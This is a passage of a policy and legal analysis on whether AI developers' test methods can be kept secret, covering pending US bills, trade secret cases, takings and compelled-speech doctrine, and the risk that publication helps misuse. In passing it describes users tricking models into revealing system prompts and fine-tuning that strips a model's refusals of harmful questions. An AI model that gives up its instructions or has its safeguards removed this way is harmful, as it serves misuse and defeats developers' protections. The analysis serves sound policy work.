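Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. In September, it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the House would need a new bill after 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Trahan may advance her revised version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

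Trahan's outline would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. It would also require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by late November, so it is unclear whether the new version addresses test methods.

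Another representative, Ted Lieu, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He will join the House Democratic leadership in January, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would let the government evaluate models directly. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. It could use its access to test whether the developer had missed something,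 though 30 days would be tight for a full evaluation using METR's method, which takes a month.

The federal arrangements are voluntary for now. An executive order of 2 June directs agencies to develop a framework for developers to offer the government early access to models for up to 30 days. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is unenforceable, so a signatory could legally refuse an auditor's request to explain how it elicited a model's capabilities.

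Executive action hasn't displaced the state laws either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the past year's main attempts as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

| Regime | What it requires on elicitation | Who sees it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Detailed description of evaluation strategies, results and adversarial testing; elicitation not named | AI Office, on request | Yes; enforceable since August 2026 |
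| EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art elicitation and an account of how the developer did it | AI Office; the public gets a high-level summary of risk results and safeguards | Yes, but only for companies that sign |
| California SB 53 | Nothing specific; summaries of risk assessments and results | Public | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing specific; summaries of risk assessments and results, with a state office able to consider more | Public | From 1 January 2027 |
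| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Nothing specific; information about risk assessments and results | Public; Under Secretary sees redacted passages; auditors and verifiers can see records they need | No |
| American AI Security Act | Information about safety tests | NSA | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an external auditor | No enforceable right for anyone to see test methods | Signed in September 2026, but voluntary |

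## Are agent scaffolds and fine-tuning recipes trade secrets?

Some scaffolds and fine-tuning recipes are probably trade secrets. A developer has a good claim to scaffold code it has never published and to fine-tuning data it built at its own expense, but a weak claim to its attempt counts and token totals. Prompts and general designs fall in between. In the main lawsuits over AI prompts and training methods, no court has ruled on whether the material was a trade secret, so these judgments rest on the wording of the statutes and on cases about other technology. Even if a claim is valid, a government might still be able to order disclosure.

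### What the law requires

Trade secret owners can sue in US federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers almost any business or technical information, including methods, processes, programs and codes, so scaffolds and fine-tuning recipes can qualify if they meet two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have "independent economic value, actual or potential," because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it by proper means.

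Most state laws follow the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law with nearly the same definition. According to *Trade Secrets*, a Case Western Reserve University library guide, 47 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it. The act's official comments list independent invention, reverse engineering and published literature among the proper means of learning a trade secret.

In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), decided in July, the Ninth Circuit ruled on who must prove whether information is "readily ascertainable" under the federal act. Three engineers had left Comet, which makes components used in chip manufacturing, for its rival XP. They took thousands of confidential files and delivered complete product designs in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million, but the appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had made XP prove that the information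 was readily ascertainable, when Comet had to prove that it wasn't. California's version of the uniform act puts this burden on the defendant.

Under the federal act, the question is whether another expert in the field could have learned the information by proper means, so XP's use of stolen files didn't matter to this question. The jury instructions asked whether the information could be learned "without significant difficulty, effort, or expense," and the appeals court objected only to what they said about who had to prove it. A scaffold that a competent rival could rebuild in a weekend would therefore not be a trade secret, but one that would take six months could be, even though the rival is free to try.

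The Ninth Circuit also treated value and secrecy as separate requirements, since information can be secret without being useful. A developer that keeps its attempt counts secret still has to show that they have some value to a competitor.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has a similar test, with two relevant differences. Its test is whether the information is generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, while the US acts refer to people who could profit from it. The directive also expressly protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of components, even if each component is well known. The US federal definition mentions "compilations" but is less explicit. A scaffold that combines familiar parts in an unusual way therefore fits the European wording especially well.

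### Why developers want to keep these methods secret

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the industry's argument at length, though for training data and not for test methods. xAI wanted a court to suspend a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that companies won't spend heavily on new methods they can't protect, and that disclosure hands competitors a "roadmap". Consumers mostly care how well a model performs, in xAI's view, while rivals have both the skill and the motive to use the technical details.

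The argument is at least as strong for elicitation, because a good method can improve a model's performance as much as a far larger training run would. A developer that published such a method would give that gain to its competitors. Much of the work of finding a good method also goes into failed attempts, which a rival with the finished recipe can skip. The rival could start using the recipe the same day, and the developer couldn't undo the disclosure.

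Lawsuits are a poor remedy once a recipe gets out, so developers have good reason to guard it in advance. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that it would be hard to prove a stolen file or method had shaped a finished model, since even the people who build these models can't fully trace how they work. If a competitor fine-tuned its model with another developer's recipe, that developer might never find out.

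The argument is weaker than it seems, however, because elicitation methods often don't transfer, as the harnesses built for individual *ARC-AGI-3* games showed. A rival with a different model and different tasks might gain little from them. A large improvement also doesn't show that the method is secret, since a well-known technique can raise a score just as much as a private one.

### The lawsuits so far

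The best-known dispute over prompts involves OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system for doctors. In February 2025, it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in a Massachusetts federal court, alleging that Pathway had tried to trick the system into revealing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). Pathway replied that it had obtained nothing nonpublic and that questioning a system through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*.

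No judge decided who was right. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025, after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity suit, but later dropped its trade-secret claims there too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports that the judge in that suit let OpenEvidence pursue claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. A company may therefore have some legal protection against people who extract its prompts even if the prompts aren't trade secrets.

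xAI's suit against OpenAI came closer to fine-tuning recipes. By the end, it rested on one claim, that a former xAI engineer had disclosed reinforcement-learning and post-training techniques for the Grok 4 model in a recruiting presentation at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in June 2026 and did not allow xAI to amend it again. As Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains, she found that xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI knew or should have known it was hearing trade secrets. She also held that passively receiving a secret is not misappropriation.

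Neither ground depends on whether the techniques were trade secrets, so the ruling doesn't help or hurt a developer that claims its recipe is one. xAI has appealed, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), but the appeals court could decide the case on the same grounds. Earlier, xAI won a temporary order that kept the engineer from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. Such an emergency order isn't a final finding that the information was a trade secret.

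The ruling on AB 2013, California's AI training data law, is the most informative on how a developer would have to prove its claim. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend the law. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote his remark that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets," but he found xAI's account of its own secrets too abstract. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it did not allege that its own were unique, much larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way.

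This ruling was only preliminary, and xAI has appealed it (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). If other courts follow the ruling, though, a developer couldn't just label its whole elicitation process a trade secret. It would have to identify the particular prompt, module or dataset that differs from what the field already knows.

Developers have a more encouraging precedent for code from self-driving cars. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a former chief executive had allegedly copied WeRide's source code and started a competitor. According to Beck Reed Riden, a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction, relying partly on an expert who said nobody could have independently developed the competitor's driving abilities in the ten weeks it took. Much of a language model's scaffold may be simpler to rebuild than self-driving software, but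 the case shows that a court can protect an AI system's private code without direct proof that a rival's product contains it.

### Scaffold code and its general design

A developer has a strong claim that its private scaffold code is a trade secret. An outsider can't work out the code from a benchmark score, and the developer has probably taken reasonable measures to protect it if it limits access and makes staff sign confidentiality agreements. But the claim covers only what the developer added. If a team downloads an open-source scaffold and changes how it summarises old messages, only that change could be secret.

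The general design is much harder to protect. Many agents have a command line and web search, keep their reasoning between steps and summarise old material (compaction). OpenAI has published an explanation of how retained reasoning and compaction raised its *ARC-AGI-3* scores, so it could hardly call that combination a secret now.

*Comet* shows where the boundary might lie. XP's expert said that anyone could open a competing product and measure its parts, and that public patents disclosed some of the underlying concepts. Comet replied that this wouldn't reveal the "strategy behind design choices," and one of its experts called its private performance data "the key" to choosing the right components. The Ninth Circuit left the dispute for a new jury. An AI developer could make Comet's argument about its records of which of fifty scaffold designs worked best. Those records may be a better secret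 than the best design itself, since a competitor who sees only that design still has to find out why it outperformed the others.

Some elicitation knowledge belongs to the employee rather than the company. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined* distinguishes facts an employee learns at work, which may be trade secrets, from the employee's personal skills. Elicitation is partly a skill, so an evaluator who has become good at spotting broken tools or ambiguous instructions can take that ability to the next job. Mondaq cites a California case in which Apple successfully argued that hiring someone who retains a competitor's knowledge isn't misappropriation without some independent wrongful act.

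### Prompts

A long prompt can take months of work, and its exact wording may be hard to guess. The five plain sentences that ARC Prize gives every model would have no value as a secret even if ARC Prize had hidden them. A prompt with dozens of worked examples from virologists has a much stronger claim to trade secret protection.

A company that uses the prompt in a public product has another problem, because users may be able to get the model to repeat it. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asks whether information can still be a trade secret if the model freely provides it. Arguably, if the prompt is easy to extract, the company didn't take reasonable measures to keep it secret, a difficulty Bloomberg Law noted when OpenEvidence first sued. The company could reply that tricking the model is an improper way to obtain the prompt, especially if the person used false credentials to get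 access. The answer may depend on how hard the prompt was to extract and what the terms of use prohibited.

Test prompts are mostly safe from this problem because the public can't use the model during a private biology evaluation, and so can't trick it into repeating its instructions. A developer should therefore find it easier to show secrecy for a test prompt than for a product's prompt, but harder to show that a competitor would pay for it.

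### Fine-tuning data and settings

Custom fine-tuning data probably has the strongest claim to trade secret protection. If a developer pays experts to write 5,000 solutions to laboratory problems, a competitor can't recover them from a test score and usually can't recover them all from the model. Building a substitute would take significant effort and expense, which is close to what the law means by information that isn't readily ascertainable. Beck Reed Riden says proprietary training data and non-public source code can qualify as trade secrets, but also notes scholars' concern that AI companies claim too much.

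The trade secret claim is weaker if the data came from public sources or the experts also sold similar work to competitors. It is also weaker for training that only removes refusals. The general technique is well known, so a report could state that the testers trained the model to answer harmful questions and still reveal little of commercial value. The dataset itself might still be secret.

Only some fine-tuning settings could qualify as trade secrets. These settings include how fast the model learns from each example, how many times it goes through the data and, in reinforcement learning, how the developer rewards it. Many usable values appear in papers or come as defaults in training software, and a developer that used them has no trade secret in those values. A new reward method that took months to perfect could qualify, and so could an unusual combination of settings. xAI's claim about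 Grok 4 was of this type, so the lack of a ruling on it matters.

Failed experiments can be trade secrets too. According to the uniform act's official comments, information can be valuable because it shows what doesn't work, for example when costly research proves that a process fails. A list of fifty abandoned fine-tuning runs would save a competitor from repeating them. It would also be excellent evidence of how hard the testers tried, so the developer's interest in secrecy conflicts with the outsider's interest in judging the test.

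### Attempt counts and compute totals

A competitor who learns that testers gave a model ten tries per challenge learns almost nothing about how to improve its own model, and could have thought of using ten tries without being told. OpenAI and Meta have already published some of these numbers for their hacking tests. Publishing a number for one model doesn't give up secrecy for the next, but it makes it hard to argue that this kind of number is commercially sensitive.

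Developers have a slightly better argument about compute. The federal definition covers financial and business information, and competitors might use the total compute for a test to estimate what a model costs to run. But customers who pay by the token can already see how many tokens a released model uses on their own tasks. The total also depends on the number of questions, the number of attempts and the length of the answers, so a competitor would struggle to work out the developer's costs from it. The total compute used for fine-tuning is more revealing, particularly for an unreleased model, and a developer might reasonably ask to give a range.

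xAI's own conduct supports the view that broad summaries are safe. A day after suing over AB 2013, it published a high-level description of its training data and said that this did not reveal its trade secrets, according to PPC Land. Its objection was to the extra detail it believed the law required.

### How quickly methods become public

Prompts can leak quickly. In February 2023, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions the day after Microsoft introduced it. Some companies now publish their system prompts. Anthropic posts those for its Claude apps, and xAI put Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, seven months before it sued over AB 2013.

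Developers and testers release scaffolds as well. In 2025, OpenAI open-sourced the code for Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The AI Security Institute has also open-sourced Inspect, its testing software. A developer that tests its model with one of these tools reveals no secret by naming it.

These examples don't show how long a good private scaffold stays private. People hear about prompts that leak and code that companies choose to release, but not about methods that remain secret, so the examples may make secrecy look more fragile than it is. They are also weak evidence of how quickly rivals could copy a scaffold, because a rival that obtains one still has to make it work with another model. The ten-week period in *WeRide* doesn't settle this, because it concerned allegedly stolen code. Developers that claim disclosure would help rivals "at once" have no better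 evidence.

### Scaffolds built only for testing

A scaffold that runs a commercial coding agent is valuable because customers pay for the results and a competitor with the code could offer a similar product sooner. But users may be able to lawfully inspect any part of the scaffold that runs on their computers.

A scaffold built only to test whether a model can help with biological weapons is easy to keep secret because it never leaves the company. Comet made a similar point about products it had not yet put on sale, which nobody could have bought and taken apart. It is harder to show that the scaffold is valuable, because no customer pays for it, and a competitor that used it might only get a higher score on its own weapons test and then have to build more safeguards.

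The developer could answer that a competitor would at least save money on its own testing. Comet made a similar argument for damages, seeking the development costs XP had avoided, and the jury accepted much of it before the appeals court vacated the award. Since the law counts potential as well as actual value, a court might decide that avoided testing costs are enough. The argument is strongest for scaffolds used in both testing and products. If a cyber test uses the same planning and memory code as a paid coding agent, publishing the test scaffold would expose part of the product.

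The table shows how strong each claim is likely to be, assuming the developer has kept the item private and can say what is new about it.

| Item | Strength of the claim | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Code of a scaffold that runs a product | Strong for original parts that users can't inspect | Whether details an agent reveals under questioning can stay secret |
| Code of a scaffold built only for testing | Moderate; easy to keep secret, but its value is uncertain | Whether saving a rival's testing costs is enough economic value |
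| General design of a scaffold | Weak, unless the design is new and hard to work out | How much detail turns a familiar design into a secret |
| Prompts | Moderate if long and costly to develop; weak if short or generic | Whether a prompt can stay secret after a model has repeated it |
| Fine-tuning data | Strong if custom-made | How precisely a developer must describe the data to prove its claim |
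| Training settings | Moderate if unusual; weak if standard | Whether post-training techniques like those in xAI's suit qualify |
| Records of failed methods | Moderate | Whether failures with one model have value to a rival with another |
| Attempt counts | Very weak | Whether any court would find economic value in them |
| Compute totals | Weak for tests; somewhat stronger for fine-tuning | Whether a total reveals enough about costs to matter |

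## Can a government compel disclosure of a trade secret?

A government can often compel disclosure even when the trade secret is valid. Trade secret law lets a developer sue a rival that steals its scaffold, but it doesn't excuse the developer from a reporting law. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive expressly preserves rules that require companies to disclose secrets to the public or to officials in the public interest. In the United States, the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that the Defend Trade Secrets Act overrode an Oregon law on reporting drug prices. A federal district judge rejected that argument, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

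American developers have two better objections, both constitutional. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the First Amendment limits its power to make people speak. A duty to file methods confidentially or to publish basic test settings would probably survive both objections, but a duty to publish a valuable scaffold in full might not.

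### What Monsanto expected when it filed

The leading case on trade secrets and takings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this data and, after a period of exclusive use, rely on it when judging competitors' applications. Monsanto sued, claiming that both practices took its property.

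The justices agreed that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as property. Whether the agency took that property depended mostly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data. The rules had changed twice, so the answer depended on the filing date:

- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law didn't say whether the agency could disclose test data. Disclosing this data was not a taking, because nobody had promised Monsanto secrecy and the industry had long attracted public concern and regulation.
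- From then until 30 September 1978, a company could mark its data as trade secrets, and the law barred the agency from disclosing data that the agency agreed were secret. Disclosing this data could be a taking, because Monsanto had relied on an explicit government guarantee.
- From 1 October 1978, the law warned companies that the agency could publish much of their safety data. Disclosure was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the terms and filed anyway in exchange for a registration.

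Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period. The Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority, and she thought any company with competent lawyers would have relied on it. The majority replied that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality. An AI developer should therefore get an express promise of confidentiality before sharing its prompts with a federal agency, rather than rely on the general criminal law.

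Monsanto also couldn't stop the agency from disclosing its data. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned an order blocking the disclosures because, when the federal government takes property for a public use, the owner can usually sue for money afterward under the Tucker Act. Compensation would cover the market value Monsanto lost when competitors gained access. The justices considered it irrelevant that the data might still be useful to Monsanto, because the value of a trade secret lies in the advantage its owner gets from exclusive access.

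By this measure, publishing the scaffold of a popular coding agent could cost its owner a lot of money, while publishing a scaffold built only for bioweapons tests might cost little.

### Why publishing cigarette ingredients was different

Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 that required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand in order of amount. The state could publish a list if publication "could reduce risks to public health" and the attorney general advised that it wouldn't be an unconstitutional taking. The companies had tried to copy each other's products through chemical analysis and failed. They argued that published lists would make copying much easier, and the state didn't dispute this.

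In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), two of three First Circuit judges ruled against the state, but for different reasons. Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion therefore carries less authority than a majority opinion would.

Torruella considered the companies' expectations, the economic harm and the nature of the government's action. The companies had some reason to expect secrecy, because Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets and neither the federal government nor any other state published complete lists by brand. Publication would have destroyed the secrets entirely, including those behind brands worth billions of dollars. Torruella found the public health benefit too speculative, because the state had shown only that publication "could" produce one.

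Torruella gave two reasons why *Monsanto* didn't require upholding the law. Monsanto had already handed over its data, whereas the tobacco companies sued before filing anything. Monsanto had also received something valuable in exchange, including a registration and ten years of exclusive use for data on new ingredients. The tobacco companies would have received only permission to keep selling a legal product, and he didn't think a state could demand a trade secret in return.

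AI developers could make the same argument against California or New York, since neither state gives them a licence or exclusive rights in return for their reports. The Supreme Court strengthened this argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit. But the Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and a model that might help someone make a biological weapon is easier to compare to a pesticide than raisins are.

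Developers might also have a weaker claim for methods they invent after a disclosure law takes effect, because they would know the rules before investing. But Torruella didn't accept that passing a law settles the question, because a state could then abolish any property right by announcing it in advance.

The tobacco companies had complied with two milder laws without suing. Texas collected the full ingredient lists but kept trade secrets from the public. Minnesota published only whether products contained particular substances, such as ammonia, arsenic and lead. Torruella saw no evidence that some combination of the two would fail to meet Massachusetts's goals.

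The newer Oregon case is more favourable to disclosure. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain large price increases and publishes their reports, but it withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. PhRMA argued that using this exception would always be a taking, and the Ninth Circuit disagreed. Oregon had never used the exception, so the judges had no particular secret or financial loss to consider. In asking the Supreme Court to hear the case, PhRMA (2026), the losing side, reads the ruling as barring drug manufacturers from ever bringing such claims, but the Ninth Circuit's official summary doesn't go that far.

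### When the state can make a company speak

A developer can object to a reporting duty as compelled speech even if nothing in the report is secret. How much justification the state needs depends on the kind of speech it compels.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The Supreme Court upheld an Ohio rule that lawyers who advertised no legal fees for losing clients must also mention that those clients might owe court costs. Under this test, a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

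*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) set limits on that test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. California had also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. The Court found that this notice would probably fail even the lenient *Zauderer* test, because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and the required wording was burdensome.

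For other commercial speech, courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny. The state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't much broader than necessary. If the speech isn't commercial, courts may apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a reporting law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report whether and how their policies defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with such posts. The judges concluded that the reports would make companies express views on politically charged questions, in categories chosen by the state, even though a company's policies are facts about the company. They held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional.

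### Are test settings factual and uncontroversial?

A list of test settings is probably closer to the lawyer's notice about court costs than to the social media reports. The model version, attempt count and token limit are facts about the developer's product that the developer can check in its own records. Reporting them doesn't require the developer to agree that the model is dangerous.

Developers could still argue that AI risk is a controversial topic. The district judge in the Oregon case refused to apply *Zauderer* for a similar reason, because drug companies had to justify themselves in a public controversy over prices. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether he was right, since it found that the law survived intermediate scrutiny anyway. But in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it had declined to block a rule that made phone shops tell customers about federal limits on radiation exposure.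 It held that a factual statement isn't controversial just because it relates to a disputed issue. An attempt count should pass that test easily.

Other items need more judgment. Testers have to decide whether a failed run was spurious, and the forecast STREAM asks for, of how far scores might rise with better elicitation, is an opinion. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to disclose how many runs failed or were repeated and letting them explain those runs in their own words.

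A requirement that developers declare their own testing adequate would be harder to defend. Experts disagree about how much elicitation is enough, so a developer might have to endorse a standard it rejects. Judge Bea made a similar distinction in his partial dissent in the Oregon case. He accepted the duties to report list prices and total sales revenue, but he would have struck down the duty to explain pricing strategy because he considered such explanations non-commercial speech.

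But the majority upheld the whole reporting requirement, so a duty to assess one's own testing wouldn't necessarily fail. Federal law has long required managers of public companies to assess whether their financial controls are effective, though securities law has its own history and a court might not extend its rules to AI tests. A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring developers to report what they did, banning false statements about it, and leaving an official or independent verifier to judge whether the testing was adequate.

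### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The closest AI case is xAI's suit over AB 2013, California's training data law. Nathan and colleagues explain that the law requires a summary covering twelve topics. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

xAI makes three claims, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*:

- The law unlawfully compels xAI to speak and discriminates on the basis of viewpoint, which would call for strict scrutiny.
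- Forced disclosure of its alleged trade secrets destroys its property.
- The law is unconstitutionally vague.

In March 2026, Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found xAI's description of its trade secrets too abstract and applied intermediate scrutiny to its speech claim. xAI appealed and asked for strict scrutiny, while California argued for a more lenient test than Bernal's. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* describes the institute's brief supporting California. The institute usually argues for stronger speech rights, but here it wants governments to have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

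The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Questions at a hearing are only weak evidence of how judges will rule. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

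According to Transformer, a broad win for xAI on speech grounds could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, while a win on property or vagueness grounds would probably do less damage to other AI laws. Lawmakers can protect a duty to report elicitation from a vagueness claim more easily than from a speech or property claim, because they can list what developers must report, such as the attempt count, token limit and scaffold version. If a law only required "a high degree of detail", STREAM's phrase, developers would have to guess how much was enough.

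A win for California wouldn't fully settle whether a law on elicitation would be upheld, because AB 2013 has a different purpose. California defends AB 2013 partly as a way to help customers choose products. The details of a bioweapons test mainly help the public and officials judge a danger to people who may never use the model. That interest is more important, but it fits *Zauderer* less well, because the state in that case was protecting customers.

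The Supreme Court could change the rules for both kinds of law. In the Oregon case, PhRMA has petitioned the Court to decide whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for government reporting requirements, and whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations about their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). In June, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

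### Keeping a confidential filing out of public records

Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including a competitor or journalist, can request the methods a developer files with a federal regulator. The act's fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

The Supreme Court broadened that exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked for each store's annual income from food stamps, and a grocery trade group opposed the request. Lower courts had long treated such information as confidential only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The justices rejected that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an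 assurance of privacy. They left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

The exemption therefore protects far more than trade secrets. A developer might even keep its attempt counts from requesters if it never published such figures and the agency promised to keep them private. Unredacted transparency reports under the FRONTIER Act would depend on this exemption to stay confidential, so an express assurance in the bill would greatly strengthen developers' position.

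State public records laws differ in how well they protect trade secrets that companies file with the government. New York's general law exempts trade secrets and company submissions whose release would substantially injure the company's competitive position, a standard that attempt counts might not meet. California's SB 53 exempts some filings outright, and any new confidential filing duty there would need similar wording. Without it, a records law can leave secrets unprotected when companies are required to file them. As the First Circuit described it, Massachusetts's public records law protected trade secrets only if a company had volunteered them to help develop policy and had been promised confidentiality.

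### How the rules apply to three kinds of duty

A duty to publish prompts, scaffold code and fine-tuning data in full would face the most serious takings claims, especially for valuable methods that developers built before the law passed. Congress could impose such a duty more easily than a state could, because a developer whose secret Congress took could usually get only compensation afterward. In *Philip Morris*, by contrast, the court blocked Massachusetts's law outright.

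Legislators could reduce the risk by following the 1978 pesticide law, which opened safety data to the public but kept manufacturing processes secret unless the agency found disclosure necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. An AI law could similarly make test results and settings public while protecting scaffold code. However, companies may use such exceptions too freely. By May 2020, drug manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, more than four per report. The total had passed 10,500 by the end of 2023, according to PhRMA, and the state had not published any of the information those claims covered.

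A duty to disclose only to a regulator is much safer under the takings rules, because the developer keeps its advantage over competitors. Texas used this approach for cigarettes. The risk arises if officials later want to publish what they received. Under *Monsanto*, a government that promises secrecy without exceptions may have to pay for breaking that promise. Legislators who might want a dangerous test failure published should therefore write the conditions for publication into the law before developers file anything. A confidential report still compels speech, but a developer would struggle to argue that the state had forced it to take a public position.

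Effort statistics, such as attempts, tokens and staff hours, are the easiest information to make public. They are facts about the developer's own work, and developers have only a weak claim that they are trade secrets, so the state would take little of value by publishing them. Minnesota's selective reporting of tobacco ingredients is a useful comparison. A duty to disclose these statistics would be easiest to defend for models already on sale. The Ninth Circuit treated Oregon's drug reports as commercial speech partly because customers could buy the drugs. If a developer uses a model only internally, it could argue that its test statistics aren't commercial speech and that the state therefore needs a stronger justification.

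## Could publishing elicitation methods help people misuse models?

Publishing some elicitation methods could help people misuse models, so a disclosure law could do harm even if it survives a constitutional challenge. This is an information hazard, the risk that true information causes harm when it spreads. But most of what outsiders need to judge a test would be of little use to an attacker. For example, the number of attempts a model got at each task would reveal almost nothing, but a dataset that makes a model better at dangerous biology could save an attacker much of the work.

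### Four ways publication could do harm

- It could give malicious users a working method. Someone who has a model but can't get good results from it could copy a developer's prompts, scaffold or fine-tuning recipe.
- It could draw attention to a promising route. A report that one kind of tool greatly raised a model's score on a weapons test shows attackers where to look, even if it contains no instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls this an attention hazard.
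- It could spoil the test. If the questions and answers are online, a new model may memorise them in training or look them up, and its score no longer shows what it can do.
- It could help rivals or hostile states get more out of their own models.

Researchers already take precautions to stop models from memorising test answers. For example, according to *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026), the code for running VirBench, a benchmark for AI agents that work with virus data, is public, but the full dataset is private. Other researchers can ask for access to it.

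Publishing elicitation methods could create a security problem by helping hostile states, whereas any help to rival companies is mainly a commercial matter for trade secret law. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates testing for dangerous capabilities from methods that elicit more of them. Countries may share an interest in telling each other about a dangerous system, but the elicitation methods "could be sensitive to share."

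### What the industry's guidance would keep private

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on biology tests sorts information into three tiers. Developers would publish the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. They would usually also name the models and give an example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. Government agencies, selected researchers and other trusted experts would see the methods in detail, including scaffolds and fine-tuning. Training data that improves a model's score on a biology test would stay private, as would a model's specific weaknesses.

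Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish details of their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to put these details in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum's guidance suggests that developers could publish the hours spent and general principles, such as the use of tools. The Forum's members are AI developers, and it cites "proprietary concerns" as well as misuse when it recommends keeping training data private. Its list of what to keep out of the public tier is therefore weak evidence that every item on it would be dangerous to publish.

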